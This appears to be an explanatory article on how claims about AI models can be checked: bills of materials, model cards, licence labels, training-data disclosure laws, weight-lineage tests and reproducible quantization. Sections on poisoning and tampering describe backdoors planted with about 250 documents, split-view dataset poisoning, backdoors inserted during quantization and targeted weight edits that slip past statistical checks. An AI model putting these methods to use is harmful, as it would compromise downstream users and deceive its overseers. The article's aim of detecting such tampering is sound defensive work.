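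AIBoMGen would record the textbook if the company used it on the platform. The company could avoid this by training on the textbook elsewhere and uploading the result as its base model. The bill would give that file's correct hash but not show how the company made it. Vandendriessche and colleagues list automatically linking bills into a full history as future work. Until such links exist, a recipient should also ask for a bill for the base model.

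A dishonest supplier can also send a complete bill to one customer and a shortened one to another, and each would see only its own copy, as AOG's customers did. *Trustworthy and Confidential SBOM Exchange* (2025) considers this attack in the design of Petra, a system for sharing SBOMs with some entries encrypted. When customers pass bills on, Petra lets them see each other's versions and notice the difference. But a customer cannot tell a deleted entry from one the supplier legitimately hid.

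*A false base model* can be listed with genuine details. If the clinic company had started from a model whose licence forbids commercial use, it could list the name and hash of a more permissive model instead. Anyone who downloaded the permissive model would find that the hash matched. This is like attaching a genuine certificate to the wrong part. The recipient can compare the delivered model's architecture and tokenizer with those of the listed model, and a mismatch may expose the lie. But many models share an architecture, so a match proves little. The recipient would then need a statistical test of whether the delivered model's weights came from the listed model's.

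Finally, an honest company can repeat *a supplier's false statement*, such as a false licence for the medical questions. TAIBOM would show who signed the claim, so a recipient would know whom to ask, but it would not prove that the claim was true. If the lie was discovered, anyone with reliable bills could search for the dataset's hash and find every listed model trained on it, much as a company searches for old copies of Poco.

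### What governments ask for

In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published minimum elements for an SBOM for AI. The list has seven groups of fields, which include a model's hash, predecessor, training methods and licence. The fields for datasets include a hash, a licence and a description of where the data came from and how it was collected and processed. The list also includes a signature from the bill's author. An issuer could use it as a checklist, and the sample entry above would need considerably more detail to satisfy it.

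The G7 list is voluntary and contains no procedure for verifying the answers. The working group accepts that a bill alone is not enough for security and recommends connecting it to other tools, such as scanners for known flaws. Scanners would help a publisher find a vulnerable library, but they wouldn't detect that a publisher had deliberately left out a dataset.

CISA's guidance, which followed in July, covers software in general and adds no fields specifically for AI. Its new elements include the author's signature and a hash for each component. CISA says the guidance creates no new requirements and doesn't cover checks of accuracy or completeness. According to TechInformed's *SBOM guidance adds detail but no test for missing components*, a White House budget office memorandum of 23 January 2026 allows US federal agencies to require SBOMs in their contracts but doesn't oblige them to.

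The EU's Cyber Resilience Act is stricter. It requires manufacturers of products with digital elements, including software, to provide an SBOM in their technical documentation. However, most manufacturers can assess their own compliance, so the requirement doesn't mean that an outsider has compared the SBOM with the product. Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026) points out that the EU's AI Act will impose parallel duties, which, unlike the G7's list, will be binding once in effect.

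Buyers who want a bill checked will usually have to arrange it themselves. A contract could require the publisher to sign the bill, supply the bills for its base model and datasets, keep its training records, and let an auditor compare those records with the bill. A person who downloads a free model has no such contract and can check little beyond the signature, the hashes and the structure of the files.

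## Model cards and dataset records: which statements can be checked

A bill of materials is mainly for software to read. People choosing a model usually read its model card. OWASP's generator takes much of a bill's content from that card, so an error on the card can reappear in the bill, where it looks more official.

Model cards and their counterpart for datasets, datasheets, both date from 2018. Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) summarise the two proposals in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues wanted a model's card to report its performance, limitations and ethical considerations. Timnit Gebru and colleagues wanted dataset makers to disclose a dataset's contents, collection method, purpose and licence. Gebru's team took the idea from electronics, where even a cheap component comes with a datasheet.

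Neither proposal included a way to verify the answers. Their purpose was to get willing publishers to write down what they knew.

### What cards contain today

Publishers tend to describe a model's engineering well but its data badly. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined 100 model cards on Hugging Face and found that over 90 per cent covered the architecture, evaluation metrics and computing power required. Coverage of several other categories fell below 50 per cent, and over 80 per cent of the cards omitted interpretability (how the model arrives at its outputs).

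In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) ran OWASP's generator on 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads. The average score for the model-card fields was 19.5 per cent, and the highest was 50 per cent. About 73 per cent of the models stated a licence, 39 per cent named a dataset and 25 per cent gave training settings. The true figures may be somewhat higher, because a generator can miss information that a publisher wrote in ordinary prose.

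Other counts of models that name their training data are lower. An earlier study cited in *When Models Meet Users* (2026) found that 14 per cent of 159,000 models did so. *Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026) puts the share at 7.1 per cent of all models on Hugging Face. Much of the difference probably comes from which models each study counted, since popular models have better cards. A study cited in *Learning From the Best* (2026) graded the cards of the 1,000 most-downloaded models higher than those of the 1,000 least-downloaded.

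None of these studies tested whether the entries were true.

### Testing a card against the model

The statements on a card differ greatly in how much a recipient can do to test them.

| Statement | Available test | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture, number of weights | Inspect the weights and settings | Who trained the model |
| File format | Inspect the files | Whether the model behaves well |
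| Benchmark score | Rerun the benchmark with the same setup | Whether the model trained on the questions |
| Licence | Read the licence file and the licences of the datasets | Whether the publisher had the rights it granted |
| Training data | Look for text that the model can recite | Any data that it cannot recite |
| Removal of harmful data | Test the ability that the data would have taught | Why the ability is weak |
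| Consent, labellers' pay | None | All of it |

The number of weights is easy to check. Files in the common safetensors format begin with a list of the model's matrices and their sizes. A matrix of 4,096 by 11,008 contains about 45 million weights, and the sum for all the matrices should match the number on the card. The files also show which format they use, including whether it is the risky pickle format.

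Benchmark scores take more work to check, because they depend on how the tester ran the model. *Kimi K3*, the card for a large open model from the Chinese laboratory Moonshot AI, has long notes on how the tests were run. For the coding test DeepSWE, Moonshot used its own harness, the software that lets a model edit files and run commands. The official leaderboard used a different harness and gave Kimi K3 a score of 67.3. Moonshot copied the score for the rival model GLM-5.2 from that model's release announcement. The card also gives a sampling setting, which controls how freely the model picks unlikely words and differs between single-step tasks and longer ones. Without such details, anyone who reruns a test may get a different score even if the publisher was honest.

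Chance also matters. Suppose a model has an 80 per cent chance of answering each of 200 questions correctly. The standard deviation of its score is

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 200) ≈ 0.028,

or 2.8 percentage points, so two honest runs can easily differ by four or five. A gap of 20 points would need another explanation, such as a fine-tune published with the original model's card. A matching score is no guarantee of ability either, because a model that has trained on the test questions will do well every time.

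Tests of training data can show that a model was trained on a text more easily than they can show that it wasn't. If the clinic company's model reproduces several pages of the pirated textbook that the company left off its list, it almost certainly trained on the book or on something that quoted it at length. Failure to reproduce any of the book proves little, because models don't memorize most of their training text word for word. A recipient can also check the stated cut-off date by asking the model about later events. Detailed knowledge of them would show that the date is wrong. Claims about the base model need a separate statistical test.

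Some of the most important answers on a datasheet cannot be checked from the dataset's files. "Datasheets for Datasets" includes questions about whether the people in the data consented to its use and how much the workers who collected it were paid. A photograph has the same pixels whether or not its subject consented, and an underpaid labeller can produce the same labels as a well-paid one. Only contracts, payment records or the people involved can confirm these answers, so a recipient without access to any of these sources has to decide whether to trust the publisher.

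### Kimi K3.1 Pro and the missing hacking data

In October 2026 Moonshot introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro, an improved Kimi K3. The company said it had removed cyber-related data from the training text and from the practice tasks used in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), while keeping general coding skills. The aim was to avoid releasing weights that would make hacking easier than ever. *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (Baptista, 2026) reports that the released model scored 81.0 per cent on Moonshot's internal test of finding and exploiting software flaws, and that a similar version without the precautions scored 90.5 per cent. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the original K3 had scored 33.3 per cent.

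Outsiders don't have the training data, so they can't check that the hacking material is gone. They can only test the model on hacking tasks. These tests are useful because most people care more about how well the model can hack than about what was in its training data. But the tests can't confirm that removing the material caused the 9.5-point drop unless testers also have a version of the model trained on the unfiltered data.

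A model could also do poorly on hacking tasks because the developer left the data in and trained it to refuse. Because the weights are open, testers could try to check for this by training the refusals away and testing again. If a little training on unrelated requests made the model good at hacking, it probably had the knowledge already.

British and American government institutes have already run this kind of behavioural test on the older model, K3. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports their results on ExploitBench, which gives a model a known flaw and measures whether it can build a working attack. Running the same test on K3.1 Pro would let people with no stake in the release compare the two models. But K3.1 Pro had much more training than K3, so it would probably score higher even if Moonshot's statement is entirely true.

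### How accurate licence labels are

Researchers have studied licences more thoroughly than most other entries, because they can compare a licence label with other documents. In 2023 the Data Provenance Initiative, a group led by Shayne Longpre, traced more than 1,800 text datasets to their sources. It found that on popular hosting sites, over 70 per cent of licences were missing and error rates exceeded 50 per cent. Some labels were more permissive than the datasets' creators had intended.

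A later audit, *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025), traced licence labels into finished software. It covered 364,000 datasets, 1.6 million models and 140,000 software projects. In 35.5 per cent of the steps from a model to an application, the application's permissive licence omitted restrictions in the model's licence.

Permissive licences such as MIT and Apache-2.0 allow almost any use, but people who pass the work on must include the licence text and the copyright notice. *Permissive-Washing* reports a scan of 1,015 datasets and 4,077 models with such labels. Only 3.5 per cent of the datasets and 4.2 per cent of the models contained the full licence text. Among the applications that used them, 74.2 per cent had both the text and a copyright notice. The researchers warn that reuse without these files may fall outside the licence. That is a real legal risk, but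 it doesn't make the labels false, because a publisher who typed "MIT" on a card and forgot to attach the text presumably did mean to allow reuse.

*Don't Trust the Label* comes closer to measuring false labels. It traced 232,270 chains from dataset to model to application, and 62.3 per cent included at least one item with no declared licence. Of the chains that began with an unlicensed dataset, 88.8 per cent led to a model with a definite licence, so the gap is hard to see from further down the chain. For example, the model all-MiniLM-L6-v2, which 1,656 applications in the study used, has an Apache-2.0 label, but nine of its 21 declared datasets have no licence and three others require adaptations to keep the same terms.

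Among chains in which every item had a licence, 37.5 per cent lost at least one type of condition between dataset and application. Permissive terms remained 95.1 per cent of the time. "Share-alike" terms, which require adaptations to keep the same conditions, remained in 739 of 15,678 chains (4.7 per cent).

The paper calls this "license laundering", a strong term for what may often be carelessness or a different view of the law. If training on a dataset is fair use, as an American court found for books in a case against Anthropic, the dataset's licence may not bind the model. The figures also count chains, so one popular dataset can be counted thousands of times. The top tenth of unlicensed datasets accounted for 89.5 per cent of the cases in which a model gained a definite licence that its dataset lacked. The study could include only models with declared training data.

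The court's ruling didn't protect Anthropic from the other claims in the case, about acquiring and keeping pirated copies, which it settled for $1.5 billion. Books3, a collection of 196,640 books from a pirate library, had circulated under an MIT licence label. A company that accepted that label would have had a licence from somebody with no right to grant one, much as the buyers of the Chinese titanium had certificates naming a producer that had never sold it. Recipients should look up the licence of each declared dataset and treat a model that declares no datasets as a legal risk.

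### Why a list of addresses does not fix a dataset

Many large image datasets are lists of web addresses with captions, so anyone who buys an expired domain in the list can change the images that later users download. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) calls this "split-view" poisoning because the curator and the user see different images.

"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical" calculated that an attacker could have spent $60 to buy control of 0.01 per cent of LAION-400M, or some 40,000 images from a list of about 400 million. The paper found no sign that anyone was doing this. A datasheet would not have revealed the altered images, because it describes what the curators saw.

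The researchers notified the datasets' maintainers and recommended publishing a hash of each image. The maintainers of six datasets published them. The hashes reveal only changes made to the images after the hashes were computed.

The same paper describes an attack on datasets that do have fixed contents. Some developers train on periodic snapshots of Wikipedia. An attacker who can predict when the snapshot will reach a page can edit the page just beforehand. Volunteers may undo the edit within minutes, but it stays in the snapshot, and the snapshot's hash will still match whenever someone checks it.

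Even without an attacker, two people who download the pages from the same list of URLs a year apart will have different datasets, because pages disappear. A developer who trains on these pages should therefore record hashes of what they downloaded. Otherwise nobody, including the developer, can later establish what the model trained on.

### What a truthful summary can miss

A person who changes 40,000 images may be changing far more than necessary. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) found that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor, a hidden response to a trigger phrase, in language models of every size tested. The models were trained from scratch and ranged from 600 million weights trained on 6 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) to 13 billion weights trained on 260 billion tokens. Researchers had generally assumed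 that an attacker needed to control a certain percentage of the training data, which would make larger models harder to poison.

At 1,000 tokens each, 250 documents would make up about one millionth of the largest model's training data. A publisher could list every source with accurate percentages, and readers still couldn't detect the documents from the list. The publisher probably wouldn't know about them either, just as a parts seller may not know about a bad certificate from further up the supply chain.

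The main experiments used a backdoor that made the model produce gibberish, and more harmful behaviour might need more documents. The largest model was also small by current standards. But the number of documents needed hardly changed over a twentyfold range of dataset sizes, and the researchers saw the same pattern when they poisoned fine-tuning data. Percentages are therefore a poor guide to this risk. A description of how the publisher screened documents from unknown authors would be more useful, although a recipient would have to take most of that on trust too.

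### Records that software can read

Croissant, a format from the industry and academic group MLCommons, is meant to make dataset records easier to compare. It describes a dataset's files, structure and licence in a standard layout, and it has a field for each file's SHA-256 hash, so software can check whether a download matches the record. An extension covers how people collected and labelled the data. Hugging Face automatically produces Croissant records for many of the datasets it hosts.

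The Data Provenance Standards come from the Data & Trust Alliance, a group of large companies, and cover a dataset's source, history and permitted use. One field gives the location of the consent documents, so an auditor knows where to look for them, though a completed field doesn't prove that anyone consented. A false location is also a more specific lie than a false claim that the data was "collected with consent".

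### The EU's training-data summary

Under the EU's AI Act, developers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of their training data. This duty began in August 2025 for new models, while developers of models already on the market have until August 2027. Developers of free open-source models without systemic risk are exempt from most of the Act's documentation duties but must still provide the summary and a copyright policy, according to *Studying AI Act Mentions* (2026). The law firm Slaughter and May explains that developers must post the summary on their official website and wherever they publicly distribute the model, no later than its release in the EU.

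The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) requires developers to list the top 10 per cent of domain names, by amount of content, from which they collected text and images, with a lower requirement for small companies. A compliant summary could easily omit a minor website with 250 poisoned pages.

The Commission has been able to enforce the duty since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict their sale and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The Act has no separate penalty for a false summary, but a false summary would presumably breach the duty to publish one. A developer that gives the Commission incorrect or misleading information in reply to a formal request faces the same maximum fine.

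The Commission sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It asked more than 30 companies how they complied with copyright rules and contacted developers that had published no summary, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. A company that ignores a request can expect a second one, and then a fine if it still doesn't answer.

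Compliance is patchy. AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency*, an academic research project, has found 80 summaries and lists 46 models that appear to need one but have none. It has graded 64 of the summaries for transparency and usefulness. One summary from Pleias, a small French developer, got an A+ for both. Twenty-seven got a D+ or worse for usefulness, including every graded summary from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Moonshot is on none of the lists, so they don't show whether it has described the data that remained after its filtering.

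These grades reflect how clear and complete a summary is. The researchers can't compare it with the training data, so a well-written false summary could get an A. The Commission could ask a developer for evidence, so it has a better chance than any reader of finding a lie.

### California's AB 2013

A California law that took effect on 1 January 2026 requires developers of generative AI systems to post a high-level summary of their training datasets. The summary must cover 12 categories of information, and the requirement applies to any system made available since January 2022, according to the law firm Goodwin (2026).

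The law sets no standard form and names no penalty. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) finds no clear path to public enforcement, though private parties could sue under California's Unfair Competition Law. It also notes that the state's privacy disclosures, which had no standard form either, were criticized as "functionally useless". There seems to be no public count of how many developers have complied.

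xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok, sued to overturn the law three days before it took effect. California wouldn't rule out enforcing it against the company, which was enough for the case to go ahead, according to the trade site PPC Land. But on 5 March a federal judge refused to suspend the law in the meantime. The judge held that xAI had not shown it was likely to win, which left open whether the law is constitutional, as the lawyer Loring (2026) stresses. xAI appealed, and its opening brief was filed in May, according to CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*.

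xAI argued that the summaries would expose trade secrets, but the judge found the argument too abstract. xAI has published EU summaries for Grok 4.5 and a voice model, and AIAL gave both a C for usefulness. This weakens any argument that a public summary must reveal secrets, though the EU and California laws require different details. California's attorney general told the appeal court in July that the state's law covers only commercial speech, because it requires facts that help consumers choose between models, according to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026).

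## Testing a claim about which model a file came from

A recipient can test whether a model came from the base model named on its card by comparing the delivered weights with the base model's weights. This is the nearest equivalent in AI to inspecting an aircraft part instead of its certificate. The summaries that the EU and California require don't let a reader confirm which base model was used, and the clinic company's bill of materials wouldn't help if it listed the wrong base model with a correct hash.

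There are two ways to test a claim about which model a file came from. A lineage test is a statistical test of whether one model descends from another. Re-derivation repeats the stated transformation on its stated inputs and compares the result with the delivered file. Re-derivation can give a definite answer, but only if the transformation produces the same bytes each time. Quantization can meet that condition, but fine-tuning usually can't, so a fine-tune usually needs a lineage test.

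### Comparing two sets of weights

Each layer of a language model contains thousands of hidden units, each with its own weights, and their order is arbitrary. Swapping unit 12 with unit 800, along with all their connections, leaves the model's answers exactly the same. Training starts from random numbers, so chance determines which unit ends up with which role. Two developers working separately may both get a unit that responds to French text, but it will hardly ever be in the same position in both models. A fine-tune starts from its parent's weights, so its units keep their positions.

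Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, turned this into a test that needs only the two files. The null hypothesis, which the test tries to reject, is that the two models' weights are statistically independent, as they would be if each developer had started from separate random numbers. For each layer, the software works as follows:

1. It measures how similar every unit in one model is to every unit in the other.
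2. It finds the one-to-one pairing with the greatest total similarity.
3. It calculates the rank correlation between the units' numbers in the two models, ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (h(h² − 1)), where d is the difference between the two numbers in a pair and h is the number of units.
4. It converts ρ into a p-value, the probability of a correlation at least that high if the models were independent.

A standard formula then combines the p-values of all the layers.

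Suppose a layer has only five units. Units 1, 2 and 5 pair with the units of the same number in a suspected fine-tune, but unit 3 pairs with unit 4 and unit 4 with unit 3. The squared differences add up to 2, so ρ = 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. Of the 120 possible orderings, five give a ρ of at least 0.9, so the p-value is about 0.04. A layer in Llama 2 7B, an open model from Meta, has 11,008 units. If nearly all of them pair with units of the same number, the p-value is too small for ordinary software to store.

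Zhu and colleagues tried the test on 21 models with this architecture, which make 210 pairs. Public documentation shows that 69 of the pairs are related, and the test gave an extremely small p-value for each. When the team compared Llama 2 with four unrelated models, the p-values ranged from 0.16 to 0.60.

Accepting any p-value below 0.01 as proof will wrongly match one unrelated pair in a hundred, so screening a file against 10,000 unrelated models would produce about 100 false matches. The related models in this experiment had p-values so low that a threshold of one in a billion would have identified them all. The false-match rate at a given threshold doesn't depend on the developers' data, because the test relies only on random starting weights and on training software that treats all units alike.

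Comparing the models' answers was much less reliable. CodeLlama is a fine-tune of Llama 2, but the predictions of some independently trained models were closer to Llama 2's than CodeLlama's were.

The weight test also supported the claim that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, was derived from Llama 2 70B. The p-value for that pair was again close to zero, while two other models of the same size had p-values of 0.57 and 0.54 against Llama 2 70B.

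However, the test cannot tell whether a related model is a parent or a sibling. Suppose the clinic company started from another developer's fine-tune of open-base-7b, which was licensed only for research, but listed open-base-7b itself as the base model. The test would correctly find that the delivered model is related to open-base-7b, so it would not detect the lie.

### Further training, reordering and splicing

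A model's origin can still be detectable after much further training. The test matched Llemma, a mathematics model descended from Llama 2, to Llama 2 even after training on another 750 billion tokens, 37.5 per cent as many as Llama 2 was trained on.

Reordering is a more serious problem. After fine-tuning, a forger can shuffle the hidden units, which takes almost no compute and doesn't change the model's answers. Most units then no longer line up with their counterparts in the original model, so the basic test finds nothing.

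Zhu and colleagues designed a more robust version of the test for this case. In Llama-type models, each hidden unit has two separate sets of incoming weights, and the model multiplies their results together. Anyone who shuffles the units has to move both sets in the same way, or the model stops working. Their test pairs the two models' units using one set of weights, pairs them again using the other, and measures how well the pairings agree. The pairings agree closely if one model is a shuffled copy of the other, whatever order the forger chose, but should agree only by chance if the models are unrelated.

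This version has no mathematical guarantee about false alarms, only experimental evidence. Its results on 141 unrelated pairs were spread fairly evenly between 0 and 1, as true p-values would be. The team also trained two models on the same data from different random starts, to see whether similar training alone could produce a match. At four points during training, the test gave 0.809, 0.443, 0.343 and 0.027. The team counts this as no false positives, but the last result would be a match at the common threshold of 0.05, which is another reason to insist on a far stricter one.

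A determined forger could replace parts of the model. To simulate this, the researchers took a fine-tune of Llama 2, removed the hidden units from one layer, and trained a new set twice as large to imitate the old ones. They repeated this for each of the 32 layers, and the test still detected the connection every time. They replaced only one layer at a time, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if a forger replaced them all.

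The researchers also compared individual layers, which is useful when someone has assembled a model from pieces of others. They worked out which layers of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B went into Llama 3.2 3B, which Meta made by cutting down the larger model. They also found parts of Mistral 7B inside StripedHyena-Nous-7B, which has a different architecture.

### When only the answers are available

Many companies let customers query a model but not download it, so outsiders cannot compare the weights. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) developed a test for this situation in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*. It works because language models remember text from late in their training slightly better than earlier text. Developers normally shuffle their training text into a random order, so an unrelated model should show no trace of that order.

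The null hypothesis is that the suspect model is independent of the original developer's training run. The developer takes a sample of training texts and measures the probability that the suspect model assigns to each one. Some texts are easier to predict than others, so the developer divides this probability by the one an unrelated reference model assigns to the same text. The test statistic is the rank correlation between the logarithm of this ratio and the text's position in the training order.

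The correlations are small, typically between 0.001 and 0.1, so the test needs many texts. For an unrelated model, the correlation varies around zero with a standard deviation of about 1/√n, where n is the number of texts. With 10,000 texts, a correlation of 0.01 is one standard deviation from zero and could easily be chance. With a million texts, the same correlation is ten standard deviations from zero, and the p-value is about 10⁻²³.

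The researchers tested 41 fine-tunes of Pythia and OLMo, two families of open models with published training data. All but six had p-values of around 10⁻⁸ or lower. The test effectively failed to link three small Pythia fine-tunes to their parent model, and one of them had a p-value of 0.64. These three had also become much worse than their parent at predicting ordinary text.

The trace also lasted through much further training. One OLMo model had trained on another 2.3 trillion tokens after the tested part of the training order, and its p-value was still below 10⁻⁴, though this took 256 million tokens of queries. Reordering the hidden units doesn't affect this test, because the model's answers stay the same. The 41 fine-tunes included some made by averaging the weights of several others, but the main results don't appear to include a blend of models from rival publishers.

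The test also revealed an apparent mistake by a respected publisher, the non-profit research group EleutherAI. The documentation for its model pythia-2.8b-deduped says that duplicates were removed from the training data. The model's answers showed no connection with the order of that dataset (p = 0.91) but a very strong one with the order of the original dataset, duplicates included (p about 10⁻⁶⁰). An earlier version under the same name did match the deduplicated data. The label matters because researchers commonly use the model to study how training works. This looks like a genuine certificate attached to the wrong part, presumably by accident, and a signature from EleutherAI would not have revealed the error.

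Unlike the weight test, this method should be able to tell a parent model from its descendant, because a model cannot contain traces of a shuffle made after it was finished.

The test's main weakness is that it requires the training order, which most developers keep private, so a recipient usually can't run it, though the developer of the original can. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest that developers disclose the order of only part of the data, such as the Wikipedia articles. Outsiders would also need some assurance that the order is real. A dishonest accuser could query the suspect model, sort the texts by its answers and present the result as the training order, which would guarantee a correlation. Publishing a timestamped hash of the order before the suspect model appears would prevent this.

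Tracing a model from text alone, without being able to query it, is harder still. One method needed several hundred thousand tokens of text. Another needed only 320 tokens, but the researchers had to retrain copies of the original model on the last part of its data in different orders. They did this mostly with tiny models of 3 million weights. The method also failed once the suspect had fine-tuned the model on a number of documents equal to 1 per cent of the original training run.

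### Repeating the quantization

Anyone who publishes a quantized copy of a model implicitly claims that quantizing that model produces the published file. You can test this by repeating the quantization and comparing the bytes. Ordinary software often passes this sort of test. When independent people rebuild the packages in one release of Debian, a version of Linux, over 96 per cent come out with the same bytes.

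Wei-Liang Liu and Cheng-Yen Tsai, in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, asked how many popular quantized models could pass. In August 2026 they took the 200 most-downloaded Hugging Face repositories of GGUF files, the format people commonly use to run models on their own computers with the program llama.cpp. Two had no weights, leaving 198. To pass, a repository had to provide or identify four things: the original weights, the version of the quantization program, any calibration file, and details of the build environment, such as the compiler and processor type.

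None of the 198 passed. The original weights and any calibration file were retrievable for 148 of them, or for 111 if the repository itself had to contain a full-precision copy. Nineteen model cards named the version of llama.cpp, but no card or file recorded the build environment. GGUF has no field for it, so the result reflects the format as much as the publishers.

Liu and Tsai tried to reproduce eight files from four of the repositories to find out what the missing records would have to contain. They used one file at roughly four bits per weight and one at eight from each repository. All four repositories came from the same publisher, which had released its full-precision weights and calibration files.

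| What the rebuilder used | Four-bit files matched | Eight-bit files matched |
|---|---|---|
| Information on the model card | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Card and recipe, default settings on an Arm processor | 0 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Card, recipe and corrected arithmetic setting on an Arm processor | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Card and recipe on an x86 processor, where the setting was already correct | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |

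The first missing item was the recipe, which sets how precisely the software stores each part of the model. A label such as "Q4_K_M" suggests a standard preset, but the publisher had kept some parts at higher precision. The file's header lists the precision of every part, so a rebuilder can copy the recipe from there. The publisher offered 23 quantized versions of the smallest model. None matched when the researchers relied on the label, but all 23 matched on an x86 processor once they used the recipe from the header.

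The other missing item was an arithmetic setting. Llama.cpp divides the weights into small blocks and stores each weight as a short code, which it multiplies by a scale for the block. It tries several scales and keeps the one with the smallest error. Some processors can calculate a × b + c in one operation and round once, while others round after the multiplication and again after the addition. To three significant figures, 1.23 × 4.56 − 5.60 is 0.00880 if you round once, but 0.0100 if you first round the product to 5.61. A difference like this can change which scale llama.cpp chooses, and therefore the codes it stores.

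With both items supplied, seven of the eight files matched exactly on an x86 processor. The exception came from an older release of llama.cpp that adapts to the machine it is built on, and the researchers couldn't find the publisher's configuration. On an Arm processor only five matched, because two more files, both eight-bit, contained blocks of zeros that the two processors encode differently, although the values are the same.

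The result of zero therefore doesn't mean that the files are impossible to reproduce. At least three of the 198 repositories offer a file that a recipient could have reproduced by copying the recipe and guessing the environment. But if a rebuild in a guessed environment doesn't match, the recipient can't tell whether the publisher tampered with the file or merely used a different computer.

Anyone rebuilding a quantized model also needs the publisher's own calibration file. This file records which weights matter most when the model processes some sample text, and the quantization program uses it to decide which weights to preserve most accurately. Liu and Tsai tried to recreate one from the sample text linked on a model card. Their values differed from the publisher's by a few thousandths of a per cent, which was enough to change 141 of the 335 parts of the quantized model.

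The arithmetic problem is easy to fix for new files. Turning off the combined operation made the results identical on the Arm and x86 processors for all four formats the researchers compared on a recent release. In their test, it made the model 0.06 per cent worse at predicting text, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. As of September 2026, llama.cpp still did not turn the operation off by default.

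### Why signing the quantized copy is not enough

A publisher's signature on a quantized copy doesn't show which model the copy came from. The person who quantizes a model is usually not its developer, so the developer's signature covers the original file and the quantizer's covers the copy. Someone who inserted a backdoor during quantization could also validly sign the result. Similarly, a repair shop's signature on a valve shows that the shop released the valve, but not that the maker's casting is still inside.

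Liu and Tsai propose that the quantizer sign a list of everything that went into the copy: the hash of the original weights, the recipe, the calibration file, the environment, and extras such as the tokenizer. Anyone could then repeat the quantization and compare the result. Those who did would publish signed reports in a transparency log, where ordinary users could look them up without rebuilding anything.

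The comparison has to be exact. The researchers considered accepting a copy that differed slightly from the rebuild, since changing the processor alone alters about 0.2 per cent of the weights in a four-bit model. Random tampering tends to change individual weights more, so a statistical check can often detect it. But a verifier who allows for several possible environments would have to tolerate up to about two million small random edits in a model with 1.5 billion weights.

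A targeted attacker needs far fewer edits. Slightly changing only the weights for a single word made the model complete "the opposite of hot is" with "hot", and none of the statistical checks detected the change. The same kind of edit failed to change the answer to another prompt. An exact comparison would always detect such an edit.

A file can be harmful even if it matches exactly. An attacker can prepare an original model that behaves well at full precision and badly only after quantization, so an honest quantizer and everyone who repeats the work will produce the same harmful file. The calibration file could also be malicious, since its hash only identifies which file the quantizer used.

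### How many random checks are enough

Repeating the quantization of a very large model takes time, so a recipient may prefer to check a random sample. In GGUF's four-bit format, a natural unit to check is a block of 256 weights. If somebody has altered a fraction f of the blocks, the chance that k random checks find at least one altered block is about

1 − (1 − f)ᵏ.

Suppose the forger has altered 1 per cent of the blocks and the recipient wants a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of them. The chance that k random checks all miss the altered blocks is 0.99ᵏ, which must be no more than 0.05. So k must be at least ln 0.05 / ln 0.99, or about 298.1, which means the recipient needs 299 checks.

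This is a small number compared with the roughly 27 million blocks in a model with seven billion weights. The size of the model hardly matters as long as the altered share stays the same. The recipient needs 2,995 checks if the forger alters 0.1 per cent of the blocks, and 29,956 if the forger alters 0.01 per cent. If the forger alters only one block, the recipient has to check 95 per cent of the model.

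Spot checks are therefore good at finding widespread changes, such as a different model under the same name, but they usually miss the careful edits an attacker would prefer. In the "hot" experiment, the weights for a single word fill six of roughly six million blocks, so 299 random checks would have had about a 0.03 per cent chance of including one of them.

To check a block, the recipient also needs the matching weights from the original model and proof that they are authentic. If the developer signed a single hash of the whole file, the recipient must download the whole file to verify those weights. A hash tree would let the recipient verify the sampled blocks without downloading the rest.

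### Rio 3.5 and a fixed ratio

In June 2026 IplanRIO, the information technology company of Rio de Janeiro's city government, released Rio-3.5-Open-397B as its own open model. IplanRIO claimed results that would have put the model among the best in the world. Within a day, a Chinese open-source group called Nex-AGI accused it of relabelling other people's work. 00INDEX wrote on the group's behalf in *Rio-3.5-Open-397B ≈ 0.6 x Nex-N2_pro + 0.4 x Qwen*, posted on GitHub, that the weights were a direct blend of Nex-AGI's own model and Alibaba's Qwen3.5.

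The accusation is easy to test because it predicts the value of every weight. Suppose a weight is 0.50 in Nex's model and 0.30 in Qwen. A 60/40 blend gives 0.6 × 0.50 + 0.4 × 0.30 = 0.42, which is 60 per cent of the way from Qwen's value to Nex's. Ordinary fine-tuning changes different weights by different amounts, so this fraction would vary widely from weight to weight. According to 快科技's *一夜反转！巴西黑马大模型翻车* (2026), a Chinese technology news report, Nex found the same 60/40 ratio in every part of all 60 layers, a result thousands of standard deviations from what would be expected by coincidence.

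A general lineage test would have been less helpful here. Nex's model is probably a descendant of Qwen, because blending two independently trained models rarely produces one that works. Rio would then have matched both models, but so would a genuine fine-tune of Nex's model. The fixed ratio pointed to a blend with no further training.

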